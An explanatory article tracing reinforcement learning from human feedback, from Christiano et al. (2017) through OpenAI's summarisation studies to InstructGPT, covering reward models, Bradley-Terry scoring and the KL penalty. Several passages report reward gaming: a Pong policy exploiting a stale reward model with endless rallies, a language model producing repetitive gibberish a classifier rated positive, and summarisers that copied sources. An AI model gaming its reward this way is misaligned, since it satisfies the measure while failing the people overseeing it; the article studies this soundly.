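# Human feedback as the basis of language-model alignment: from Christiano et al. (2017) to direct preference optimisation

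## What is training on human feedback, and why is it needed?

Training on human feedback uses people's judgements to change how a language model behaves. Annotators, who are usually paid, write example answers or read several answers from a model and mark the best one. Developers then adjust the model so that it produces more answers like those the annotators wrote or preferred. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a second model learns to predict the annotators' choices and the first model learns to produce answers that the second rates highly. Researchers first used RLHF on simulated robots and Atari games. It became widely known through ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022 and says it trained with RLHF.

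*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) traces RLHF to problems whose goal is hard to specify. A programmer can write a rule that checks whether a chess program has won, but nobody has a comparable rule for whether a letter of condolence is tactful or whether an explanation of compound interest suits a twelve-year-old. People can often judge both by reading the text, and RLHF uses their judgments as a training signal.

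### What a base model learns

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next token. Developers train it on a very large collection of text, much of it from the web, adjusting it to give a higher probability to the token that came next in each passage. To generate text, software picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and repeats.

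A model can pick up a great deal of knowledge this way, since facts about Paris help in predicting what follows "The capital of France is". But the model is trained to produce likely continuations, and a likely continuation of a question on the web may not be an answer. Lambert gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?", which a base model might continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. This isn't a mistake in next-token prediction, because quiz sheets contain lists of similar questions.

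*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced InstructGPT, an assistant model that OpenAI built from the base model GPT-3. The researchers gave both models a request, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 produced three more story requests, none of them about a frog, while InstructGPT started telling the story. The researchers chose the prompt to illustrate this difference but did not hand-pick the outputs, so the example shows that GPT-3 can respond this way but not how often it does. In another example, they asked what a list does in a short piece of code. GPT-3 output four multiple-choice options and no answer, though the researchers note that it does answer that question about half the time.

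So a base model often has the ability, but its behaviour is unreliable. Lambert shows the same thing with a newer and larger model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base. He gave it the opening words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It correctly continued with George W. Bush, then went on to Jeb Bush, John McCain, an executive order, plant breeders' rights and a calendar entry for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI built on the same Llama family, replied in two sentences that Bush was president and gave the dates of his two terms.

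Users can partly work around this by writing a prompt that resembles a document in which an answer comes next, such as a few questions with their answers followed by the new question. For their own tests of GPT-3, two of the InstructGPT researchers held a competition in which each spent an hour looking for the best opening text. Most users won't do that, and such a prompt is a weak way to convey everything else they want, such as that the answer should be true. Web text contains plenty of falsehood and abuse, and a good predictor will reproduce both where the context makes them likely. Ouyang and colleagues call the objective of predicting the next token of a web page "misaligned" because it differs from the objective of following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

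Researchers disagree about whether the later training adds much to the base model or mostly brings out what it already contains. Lambert has long favoured the second view, which he calls elicitation. By 2026 he expects it to hold only for lighter training recipes, because developers of the largest models now put much more computation into the later stages.

### Demonstrations, comparisons and ratings

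A demonstration is an answer that a person writes for the model to imitate. For example, an annotator might be given the prompt "Explain photosynthesis to a six-year-old" and write the explanation. Developers use demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which continues the base model's training on prompts followed by good answers. The objective is still next-token prediction, but developers usually train the model to predict only the answer's tokens, so that it learns to produce answers and not users' questions.

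A comparison is a judgement of which of two or more outputs is better. For example, an annotator might read two explanations of photosynthesis and pick one. A ranking of several answers can be broken into pairwise comparisons, so ranking four answers gives six. Some developers also record how strong the preference is. Lambert describes a five-point scale that runs from "A is much better" to "B is much better" with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale with no midpoint, which rules out ties. Developers commonly discard the strength and train only on which answer was preferred.

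A numerical rating is a score for a single answer, such as 4 out of 5. Ratings hold some information that comparisons lack, because two excellent answers and two terrible ones can produce identical comparisons. But ratings depend on a shared scale. A strict annotator's 3 may be a lenient annotator's 4, and the same person's standards may drift over an afternoon, though all of them might still agree on which of two answers is better. According to Lambert, common practice is to train on rankings and keep ratings as supplementary data. Ouyang and colleagues similarly used rankings for training and a scale of 1 to 7 for evaluating the finished models. Researchers can also turn ratings into comparisons by pairing the highest-rated answer to a prompt with a lower-rated one.

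The answer that wins a comparison is not necessarily good, because it only has to be better than the other answer, and both may be wrong.

One reason to use comparisons, even though demonstrations show the model exactly what to write, is that judging an answer is often easier than writing one. Lambert calls this a core intuition behind the method but cites no study for it, so it is probably best to treat it as a plausible rule of thumb. His example of a task with no correct answer is a pair of short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by two different chatbots. Most people could say within a minute which they preferred, but far fewer could write a better one. If that holds generally, annotators can push a model towards better poems than they could write themselves, whereas a model that imitates their demonstrations learns from poems they were able to write. Comparisons also show the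 model what to avoid, which demonstrations don't.

The rule has exceptions. A clumsy rhyme is easy to spot, but finding a subtle error in a long computer program can take longer than writing the program.

### Policy, reward and the reference model

RLHF borrows its vocabulary from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to improve a numerical score. Lambert explains the terms using the example of a thermostat that must keep a room at 70°F. A policy is the rule for choosing what to do in each situation, here "turn the heater on if the room is below 70". A reward is a number that measures how good the result was, here 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The thermostat starts by switching the heater on and off at random, and over many attempts it settles on a rule that gets more reward.

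The policy is the language model itself, which gives each possible output a probability. For the prompt "Say hello", it might give "Hello!" a probability of 60%, "Hi there" 30%, and all other outputs the remaining 10% between them. The prompt is the situation, and the whole answer counts as one action. In the standard set-up, the attempt ends after that answer, and the model receives a single reward for it.

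A thermometer can supply the thermostat's reward, but no instrument measures helpfulness, and having a person score every answer during training would be slow and expensive. Developers therefore use a reward model, which is trained on comparisons to give an output a score that predicts human preference. It might give 2.0 to a clear recipe and 0.5 to one that leaves out the oven temperature. Developers usually make a reward model from a language model by replacing the part that predicts the next token with a part that outputs a single number.

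The reward model only approximates the annotators' judgments, so a policy trained solely to raise its score may produce outputs that score well but read badly. To limit this, developers keep the policy close to a fixed reference model, usually a saved copy of the model after supervised fine-tuning. If that copy writes plain English and the policy begins to fill its answers with odd symbols, comparing the two reveals the drift.

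KL divergence (short for Kullback-Leibler) puts a number on that gap. It measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a policy P and a reference model Q the formula is

KL(P‖Q) = sum over all outputs of P(output) × log( P(output) / Q(output) )

Suppose only two greetings are possible. The reference model gives each of them 50%, and after some training the policy gives them 90% and 10%. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. It would be zero if the policy had stayed at 50% each. Swapping the two distributions gives about 0.51, so KL divergence is not strictly a distance, although practitioners often call it one. In the original order, the divergence becomes large when the policy puts a lot of probability on outputs that the reference model would almost never produce, which are the main concern.

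During reinforcement learning, developers multiply the divergence by a constant, usually written β, and subtract the result from the reward. The larger β is, the closer the policy stays to the reference model and the less freely it can change to increase the reward.

### From choices to scores: the Bradley-Terry model

Reinforcement learning needs numerical rewards, but annotators supply choices between answers. Researchers usually convert these choices into numbers with the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each item has a hidden positive strength, and that the probability of one item beating another is the first item's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. An answer of strength 3 therefore beats an answer of strength 1 three times in four.

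It is more convenient to work with scores that can take any value, positive or negative. Writing each strength as e raised to the power of a score r turns the assumption into

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Let answer A have a score of 3 and answer B a score of 2. The gap is 1, and sigmoid(1) = 1 / (1 + 0.368) = 0.73, so the model predicts that annotators will prefer A 73% of the time. Raise A's score to 4 and the gap becomes 2, which gives 1 / (1 + 0.135) = 0.88, or 88%. Equal scores give 50%. Each extra point multiplies the odds in A's favour by about 2.7, whatever the starting point. (In the language of statistics, the score difference is the log odds of the preference.)

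The formula uses only the difference between the scores. If we add 100 to both, so that A has 103 and B has 102, the gap is still 1 and the prediction is still 73%. Adding any constant c to every score leaves the predictions unchanged, because (r(A) + c) − (r(B) + c) = r(A) − r(B), so a score of 3 means nothing by itself. Ouyang and colleagues used this freedom to shift their reward model's scores so that the annotators' demonstrations averaged zero. Doubling the scores from 3 and 2 to 6 and 4, however, widens the gap to 2 and raises the prediction from 73% to 88%.

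The constant can differ between prompts, as long as annotators only compare answers to the same prompt. These comparisons therefore can't show whether a poem that scores 3 is better than tax advice that scores 2.

To fit a reward model, developers run it on both answers in each comparison and compute a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the annotator's choice. If the model scored A one point above B, the penalty is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B. Training adjusts the reward model to lower the average penalty across all the comparisons, which widens the gaps it got right and narrows or reverses those it got wrong.

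The formula makes some strong assumptions about people. If annotators prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, the formula implies that they prefer A to C 88% of the time. Real preferences can be less consistent, and can even be circular. The formula also doesn't distinguish between one annotator who chooses A 73% of the time and a group in which 73% firmly prefer A and the rest firmly prefer B. Lambert still considers the Bradley-Terry form a useful approximation that often works well.

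### The three stages

The classic recipe, which InstructGPT established for general-purpose assistants, has three stages. Developers first fine-tune a base model on demonstrations, so that it answers instead of continuing the text. They then collect comparisons between model outputs and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to raise the fine-tuned model's score on the reward model, while the KL penalty keeps it near its starting point. As of 2026, as Lambert recounts, leading developers run many more rounds than this and add other kinds of reward, such as automatic checks of mathematical answers.

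Researchers often call the result an "aligned" model, which here means a model trained towards the judgements of particular people. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the preferences behind InstructGPT were mostly those of the annotators they hired and of the researchers who wrote the instructions, and they do not claim that these represent human values in general.

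## How did Christiano et al. replace a reward function with human comparisons?

Reinforcement learning needs a reward that a computer can calculate, such as the score in an Atari game. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) looked for a way to train a system when nobody knows how to write such a reward. Their examples were robots that clean a table or scramble an egg. A programmer would have to define a good scrambled egg in terms of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple definition would often reward behaviour that nobody wanted. People can't always demonstrate the task instead, for instance when the robot has many joints and a body very different from a human's. A person could watch the robot and give every reward, but training could require them to do this for hundreds or thousands of hours.

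Instead of writing a reward function, Christiano et al. had people compare a small sample of short video clips. They fitted a reward model to those comparisons and used it to supply the reward throughout training. The basic idea was already several years old, but earlier researchers had only tried it on much simpler tasks.

### Earlier attempts

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, replaced the reward with a model of one person's approval. In their system, TAMER, a trainer watches the program act and presses one key for good and another for bad. The program learns to predict the key presses from the situation and the action, then takes the action with the highest predicted approval. It is not designed to maximise long-run approval, because Knox and Stone assumed that an attentive trainer has already considered an action's later effects.

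Nine people trained TAMER to play Tetris. By the third game it averaged about 66 lines per game, when most of the automatic methods in the comparison had not begun to improve. The best of those methods eventually cleared more than 586,000 lines, but it needed 3,000 games. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could make TAMER any better.

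TAMER learned only when a trainer was watching and pressing keys, and it modelled the trainer's approval as a weighted sum of features that the researchers had designed. That was enough for Tetris and for a simulated car that must rock back and forth to climb a hill. Atari games are much harder, since a policy may need thousands of hours of play to become good at one. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) describes a later version of TAMER, from 2018, that used a deep neural network and outperformed its own trainers at the task.

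Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag worked with rankings. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011), they tested their method on a robot in a maze and on a pair of interacting robots. In *APRIL* (2012), they tried to reduce the number of rankings. After each attempt at the task, an expert only had to say whether it was better than the best attempt so far. On the car problem and on a simulated cancer treatment, about 15 of these judgements were enough to match a method that starts from an expert's demonstration.

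However, a simple rule made those judgements in place of a human expert, for example by preferring the treatment that left the lowest total of tumour size and toxicity. The method also assumed that an attempt's value was a weighted sum of the time it spent in each kind of situation. And the expert had to judge each attempt as a whole, which takes time. In *Programming by Feedback*, Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014) acknowledged that long demonstrations make ranking mistakes more likely.

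The idea of comparing short clips came from Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli. In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), they proposed showing an expert two brief runs from the same starting point, some only ten time steps long, and asking which was closer to the desired behaviour. Their software picked questions for their expected effect on its estimates, and on the car problem it took more than 500 random questions to match 50 picked this way. But their expert was a program, their policies relied on hand-made features, and their simulator had to be able to start from any state they chose. Christiano and colleagues doubted that this approach would carry over to complex tasks, where the system could never reach most randomly chosen states.

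### The training loop

Christiano and colleagues kept the short clips but used deep neural networks for both the policy and the reward model. For Atari, the reward model received only the last four screen images, with no hand-made features. Three processes ran at the same time:

1. The policy played the game or moved the robot, and a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted it to collect more of the reward that the reward model predicted.
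2. Software cut pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, out of this play and sent them to an annotator, who picked the better clip.
3. The reward model trained on the annotators' choices, and its latest version went back to the first process.

Policy training, the collection of human comparisons and reward-model fitting ran in parallel, so the policy could keep training while people compared clips at their own pace, usually taking three to five seconds per pair.

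Suppose an annotator is comparing two clips of Pong. The policy's paddle returns the ball in the left clip and misses it in the right, so the annotator presses the left arrow key. Annotators could also press a key for "tie", which the researchers recorded as an even split between the two clips, or one for "can't tell", which removed the pair from the data.

The annotator judges a whole clip, but the policy needs a reward at every moment. The reward model gives each moment a score and adds up the scores over each clip, and the two totals go into the Bradley-Terry formula. When the annotator picks the left clip, training raises the scores of moments like those in the left clip and lowers the scores of moments like those in the right one. Annotators don't mark which moment decided their choice, but in Pong, for example, a ball getting past the opponent's paddle will often appear in the clips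 they prefer, so its score should rise over thousands of comparisons.

Because the reward model keeps changing, Christiano et al. chose reinforcement-learning algorithms that cope well with changing rewards. Unlike the later language-model recipe, their method had no reference model or KL penalty. The policy started out acting at random, so there was no earlier behaviour worth preserving. The main protection against a faulty reward model was a steady supply of new comparisons.

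Christiano et al. also had to make sure that the policy couldn't learn the goal from anything other than the comparisons. They blacked out the score on the Atari screens, since a reward model could have read it. They hid the ends of episodes, because a simulation that stops whenever the robot falls over reveals that falling is bad.

### Choosing questions and allowing for mistakes

The researchers trained an ensemble of three reward models, each on a different random resampling of the comparisons, and averaged their scores after putting them on a common scale. Averaging steadied the reward, and differences between the models' predictions gave a rough measure of uncertainty. If all three models predict the same winner, an annotator's answer probably won't add much, so the software drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed and sent annotators the pairs on which the predictions varied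 most.

Christiano and colleagues called this method a crude approximation and found that on some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) later compared ways of choosing pairs for a newer algorithm that was learning to make a simulated four-legged robot walk. But there, choosing the most uncertain pairs beat random choice, even though more of those pairs turned out to be ties. That result comes from one task with simulated annotators, and how much careful selection helps probably depends on the task.

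Annotators also make mistakes. Under the plain Bradley-Terry formula, the chance of someone choosing the worse clip falls almost to zero when the gap in scores is large. In practice people press the wrong key or look away, however obvious the answer is. The researchers therefore assumed a 10% chance that the annotator answers at random. Half of all random answers are right by luck, so this puts the rate of careless errors at 5%, and the adjusted prediction is

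P(left preferred) = 0.9 × (Bradley-Terry prediction) + 0.05

The adjustment keeps the prediction between 5% and 95%. If the reward model scores the left clip ten points above the right one and the annotator presses the right arrow key by accident, the plain formula gives a penalty of about 10. With the adjustment, the penalty is about 3, and widening the gap further hardly increases it, so training on the slip barely changes the reward model's scores.

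Noisy answers remained a problem for this family of methods. Lee and colleagues tested a re-implementation of the 2017 approach and the newer algorithm on simulated annotators who gave the wrong answer 10% of the time, and both often performed poorly. But their reward models used the plain formula, without the allowance for random answers, so we can't tell from this test how much that allowance would have helped.

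### Results on robots and Atari games

The first experiments used tasks that already had a reward function, which the researchers hid from the policy and used only to measure its performance. They compared training on human labels with ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward and with training on synthetic labels, which came from a program that always preferred the clip with more true reward.

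Christiano et al. tested the method on eight simulated robotics tasks, such as making a one-legged robot hop forwards or keeping a pendulum upright. With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched reinforcement learning on the true reward, although its progress was less stable. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient. With 1,400 synthetic labels, the method did slightly better than training on the true reward. Christiano et al. suggest that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it also rewarded behaviour that usually comes just before success.

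On a task with a four-legged robot called Ant, human labels clearly outperformed synthetic ones. The written instructions usefully told annotators to look first at whether the robot was standing upright. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it was less effective. The annotators were applying a goal that the researchers had described in a sentence or two, rather than their own preferences about how robots should move, so part of the success on Ant was due to the instructions.

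Atari was harder. The researchers used seven games and collected 5,500 human comparisons for each. Annotators played the game for five minutes before comparing pairs of clips, and were told to "select the one in which better things happen". With synthetic labels, the policy matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong, and approached it more slowly on Seaquest and Qbert. On Space Invaders and Breakout it improved a lot but never caught up. Human labels usually did as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 3,300 synthetic labels, which is 40% fewer. The researchers attributed the shortfall to mistakes, inconsistency between annotators, and people working at uneven rates, which left many labels bunched around similar situations.

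The policy trained on human labels never got past the first level of Qbert, a game about hopping between blocks to change their colour. Synthetic labels eventually worked on the same game, so the problem was probably in the human judgements. Christiano and colleagues suspect that a clip of a second or two of Qbert is confusing to watch.

In the racing game Enduro, by contrast, the policy trained on human comparisons outperformed the same reinforcement-learning algorithm trained on the real score. The player scores by overtaking cars, and a policy that acts at random hardly ever does so, which leaves it very little to learn from. Synthetic labels had the same problem, whereas human annotators tended to reward any progress towards passing a car. The resulting policy was still only comparable to DQN, an older algorithm that learns from the score.

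Each human-label result comes from a single run, whereas each synthetic-label result is an average over five runs for the robotics tasks and three for Atari. Reinforcement learning results vary a good deal from run to run, so I would not read much into small differences between human and synthetic labels on any one task. One of the paper's authors provided the human labels for two of the robotics tasks, Reacher and Cheetah, because the team was short of time.

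### What the labels cost

Christiano and colleagues put the computing cost for an Atari game at about $25, for one day on a rented machine. Five thousand comparisons took roughly five hours of work, or about $36 at the US minimum wage. These figures leave out the researchers' own time and any failed attempts. Because human labour was no longer much more expensive than computing, the team thought that cutting the number of labels further would bring diminishing returns.

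Scoring all of the play by hand would have taken far more work than comparing clips. The Atari policies trained for 50 million time steps, which is around 930 hours of play at the speed of the clips, and annotators saw about half of one per cent of that.

Comparing short clips also made better use of people's time than comparing whole attempts. Christiano and colleagues gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour and colleagues had in their experiments, but used less than ten times as much human time.

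### Behaviours with no reward function

The method is most useful for goals that nobody has written down as a reward, and the researchers tried three of these. They used 900 comparisons to teach the one-legged robot to do backflips, landing upright each time, and 800 to teach a two-legged robot to move forward on one leg. Each of these took less than an hour. In Enduro, about 1,300 comparisons taught a policy to drive level with other cars without overtaking them, although changes in the background confused it.

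Christiano et al. gave all the feedback for these behaviours themselves. They knew what they wanted and how the algorithm worked, so an outside annotator might well have needed more than an hour. There was also no true score to check the results against, so the only evidence of success is the videos and their own assessment.

### What happened when they removed parts of the method

Christiano et al. removed parts of the method one at a time to find out which mattered. They used only synthetic labels, so these tests measure how the algorithm responds to perfect answers but not how people would cope with a different kind of question.

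In one test, the researchers replaced comparisons with scores, training the reward model to predict the true total reward of each clip. This worked much worse than comparisons on the robotics tasks, probably because the rewards vary so widely in size that they are hard to predict. On Atari, where the researchers had already reduced rewards to little more than their sign, neither kind of label was consistently better. They used comparisons mainly because they had found that people give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores.

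Another test, on the robots only, replaced clips with single frames. The policies did much worse, and the researchers estimated that matching the results from clips would have taken significantly more comparisons. A still image of a robot in mid-air doesn't show whether it is jumping or falling. Longer clips gave more information per comparison but less per frame. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was going on. Beyond a certain length, judging time grew roughly in proportion to clip length, and the researchers aimed for the shortest clips past that point.

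In the most important test for later work, the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training and did not update the reward model after that. The results were poor, and some of the behaviour was bizarre. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

The reward model had captured only part of the goal. In early clips of Pong, the policy mostly misses the ball, so the comparisons provide plenty of information about missing and presumably little about how to beat the opponent. As the policy improves, it reaches situations that no annotator has judged, where the reward model's output is a guess. When annotators keep comparing new clips, they see the endless rallies and can rate them below clips in which the policy scores. Christiano and colleagues concluded that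 human feedback generally has to continue alongside reinforcement learning.

The exact labelling schedule seems to matter less. In the 2017 experiments, the labelling rate fell as training went on. Lee and colleagues later compared this pattern with a constant rate and a rising one, using the same total number of simulated answers for each, and found little difference on most tasks. All three schedules added new comparisons during training.

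## How was the method carried over to language models?

The policies that Christiano and colleagues trained began by acting at random, so they had no abilities to lose. A language model can already write fluent English before it is trained on human feedback, and training it on a faulty reward can destroy that ability. Researchers at OpenAI worked on this problem in three studies between 2019 and 2021, mostly using summarisation as the test case. The method used to train InstructGPT developed from this work.

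### What changes when the output is text

A policy playing Pong chooses a movement many times a second, and the reward model scores every moment. With a language model, the whole answer to a prompt counts as one action and gets a single score, so the policy gets no information about which sentences raised or lowered it.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, combined this set-up with a KL penalty. For each answer that the policy produced, they calculated

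reward = reward-model score − β × log( policy's probability of the answer / reference model's probability of the answer )

Averaged over many answers, the second term is β times the KL divergence. The researchers set β to 0.1 for news summaries. At that value, a summary loses 0.3 points if it is 20 times as likely under the policy as under the reference model, and a string of nonsense that has become a billion times as likely loses about 2.1. That is a heavy deduction, because the researchers had scaled the scores so that the reference model's outputs typically varied by about one point.

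To see what would happen without the penalty, they trained a policy to produce cheerful text, using an automatic classifier of Amazon reviews in place of human judges. The policy's outputs included "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily", and the classifier rated such text 99.97% likely to be positive. Rewarding the policy for varied outputs only produced a different kind of gibberish.

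In the style tasks, annotators judged only how cheerful or descriptive a passage was. The researchers relied on the penalty for departing from the reference model to keep the text coherent and on topic.

### Summaries that copied

Ziegler and colleagues used a version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They gave it four tasks. Two were to continue an excerpt from a book, one with positive, happy text and the other with vividly descriptive text. The other two were to summarise news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and to summarise posts from Reddit, where people often end a long post with their own summary, headed "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). Annotators from the labelling company Scale AI saw four outputs at a time and picked the best.

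The style tasks needed few labels. Annotators preferred continuations from a model trained on 5,000 comparisons to the original model's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for descriptiveness. Using 20,000 comparisons gave no clear improvement. Annotators also preferred the cheerful model to one trained on the Amazon classifier 77% of the time, so the human judgements reflected something that a ready-made measure of positive sentiment did not.

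For summaries, the researchers collected 60,000 labels per dataset. Annotators preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones at suspiciously high rates, 96% of the time on Reddit and 84% on news. But they preferred the first three sentences of the original text to the model's summary 55% of the time on Reddit and 60% on news.

The model had learned to copy, taking whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% on news. It selected sentences fairly well, and rarely copied the opening words of a Reddit post that began with "hi" or "okay". Copying also kept its summaries truthful. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset and found 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries accurate. For a model trained only to imitate the human-written summaries, the figures were 8 for Reddit and 19 for news, because it paraphrased badly and often swapped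 people's names.

Ziegler and colleagues offered two explanations for the copying. The first was that the instructions told annotators to penalise information that wasn't in the text but didn't mention copying, so copying was the easiest way for the model to satisfy the instructions. This doesn't explain why annotators preferred copied sentences to human-written ones. The researchers also suspected that some annotators were mainly checking whether a summary matched the source word for word, which is much quicker than judging whether it covers the right points. The reward model would then have learned the same shortcut, and training the policy on its scores would have encouraged copying.

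Some disagreement was unavoidable, since one summary may be accurate but dull and another lively but incomplete. When two of the researchers each picked the best of four outputs, they agreed about 60% of the time, while guessing would give 25%. Researchers and annotators agreed less often, around 40% of the time, though the paper gives two conflicting sets of figures, all between 38% and 46%. In an earlier version of the study, annotators rated outputs from 1 to 10, but as often happens with such ratings, their scales differed and drifted over time.

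Ziegler and colleagues blamed the quality of the data, which the speed of collection had made worse. They had gathered labels continuously while the policy trained, because the 2017 work had found that a reward model needs fresh comparisons. This seemed to help with summaries. For Reddit posts, annotators preferred the resulting model to one trained only on labels of the original model's outputs, by 64% to 36% in the detailed results, although the paper's introduction gives 71%. Continuous collection made no difference to the style tasks. It also required quick answers, and the reward model could already have trained on some of a careless annotator's answers by the time Scale identified that person. The researchers recommended working in batches instead, by collecting comparisons, fitting the reward model, training the policy, and then collecting more comparisons on the new policy's outputs.

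One of their training runs failed in a different way, because a code change reversed the sign of the reward and trained the policy to produce low-scoring text. This would usually have made the text incoherent, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the model minimised the score while staying close to natural language. Because the instructions for the cheerful task told annotators to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, the model learned to write only sexually explicit text, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep while it trained and discovered the problem only when the run had finished. They suggested letting annotators stop training, much as Toyota's workers can pull a cord to halt a production line.

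### Closer work with annotators

The next study, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), focused on Reddit. The researchers selected 123,169 posts whose own summaries were 24 to 48 tokens long. Roughly two thirds of the posts were about relationships. They first fine-tuned models in the style of GPT-3 on the human-written summaries, then collected 64,832 comparisons in batches, each between two summaries instead of the earlier four.

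The researchers also spent far more time with the annotators. They did many comparisons themselves before writing the instructions. During paid training, new annotators sometimes saw immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Only those who were fast and accurate enough stayed on. Annotators could ask questions in a shared chat room, attend office hours or discuss disagreements on a video call. Before reading a post, they wrote down what they thought each summary meant. This revealed ambiguities they might otherwise have missed, because people who know the full story tend to fill gaps in a summary without noticing.

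On one set of comparisons, annotators agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those from 2019. On the hardest pairs, in which both summaries came from the same trained policy, researchers agreed with each other only about 65% of the time. After they discussed a comparison, agreement rose to about 95%, which suggests that much of the disagreement came from hurried or incomplete reading as well as from differences in taste.

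Stiennon and colleagues also tried cleaning the data after collecting it, but this generally made the reward model less accurate. Dropping the answers that annotators were unsure about lowered accuracy, and leaving out the annotators who agreed least with the others didn't improve it. Taking the majority view of three annotators raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but the team still usually bought one label per pair because three labels on one pair cost as much as one label on each of three pairs.

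The trained models did well. Annotators preferred summaries from a model with 1.3 billion parameters to the human-written ones 61% of the time. A model ten times larger, trained only to imitate the human-written summaries, managed 43%. With 6.7 billion parameters, the model trained on comparisons won about 70% of the time. Some of that was length, since it wrote longer summaries than the Reddit users had, and a statistical correction brought the figure down to about 65%. (The researchers also found that training too hard against the reward model eventually made summaries worse.)

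Beating these human-written summaries is less impressive than it sounds, because Reddit users wrote them quickly for their own posts. One sample in the 2019 study is a long, thoughtful post about a musician, which its author summarised as "Emma music gud yes very love magic". Stiennon and colleagues filtered out many of the worst summaries, but annotators still gave full marks on a seven-point scale to only 23% of those that remained, compared with 45% of the summaries from the 6.7-billion-parameter model.

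This model did not rely on copying. It shared slightly fewer word pairs with the original posts than the model trained on imitation did. Closer supervision of annotators, larger models, and starting from a model that had already learned to imitate human summaries could each have contributed, but nobody ran an experiment to separate their effects. In the 2019 study, starting from a model trained to imitate summaries had cut whole-sentence copying on Reddit from 71% to 6%, with the same kind of annotators.

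The researchers then gave the models news articles, with no further training. On a seven-point scale, annotators gave the 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on human comparisons an average of 5.25, compared with 4.41 for a model of the same size that had only imitated Reddit summaries. A model trained on news summaries scored 5.4, and the human-written summaries scored 5.54. The comparison-trained model came close to these scores with summaries little more than half as long, so what it had learned from comparisons was not specific to Reddit posts.

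The article's first three sentences scored highest, at 6.23. Annotators in 2019 had shown the same preference, so Stiennon and colleagues examined 143 of these judgements. In 20 of them, the annotator had rated the opening sentences at least three points above the human-written summary. Thirteen of those 20 summaries left out a key point, often because the journalist assumed that readers had seen the headline, and ten contained information that wasn't in the article. The annotators' judgements were reasonable because the human-written summaries, the supposed gold standard, were poor. On Reddit, where the opening of a post is rarely a good summary, the closely supervised annotators gave simple copying low marks. The 2019 annotators' preference for copied text therefore looks like a fault on Reddit but at least partly justified on news.

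Stiennon and colleagues' comparisons took thousands of hours of annotators' time, and training the larger model with reinforcement learning took about 320 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one specialised processor running for a day). They couldn't also afford to have annotators write good summaries for a model to imitate, so their study doesn't show whether comparisons were a better use of the money than such demonstrations.

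### Judging a book in pieces

Judging a summary of a novel requires reading the novel, which takes far longer than the minute or so needed to read a Reddit post. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) found that their annotators took more than 12 hours to read each book and about another hour to write a summary. They treated book summarization as a small example of scalable oversight, the problem of supervising models on tasks that people can't easily judge.

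"Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback" (2021) used task decomposition, splitting a task into parts that people can judge. Software cut each book into about 200 passages of around 600 tokens. A model based on GPT-3 summarised each passage, with its summaries of earlier passages as context. The software then joined 10 to 13 of these summaries, and the same model summarised the result. This was repeated, usually for three rounds above the original passages, until one summary of the whole book remained.

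Annotators wrote or compared summaries for individual steps in summarising a book. For a passage, they read the original text, and for a later step, they read the model's summaries instead. Judging a whole book would have taken over 50 times as long as one step. The researchers estimated that annotators could have summarised at most 2,000 books in the time they took to produce 100,000 demonstrations and comparisons.

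The short passages also let Wu and colleagues run the test missing from the Reddit study, in which the same annotators supplied both demonstrations and comparisons. A model trained on 5,000 of each did about as well as one trained on 10,000 demonstrations. With 10,000 of each, it clearly beat a model trained on 20,000 demonstrations. Each comparison also took 1.8 minutes to collect, less than a third as long as a demonstration. So in this task demonstrations were valuable at first, but after that comparisons were a better use of the annotators' time.

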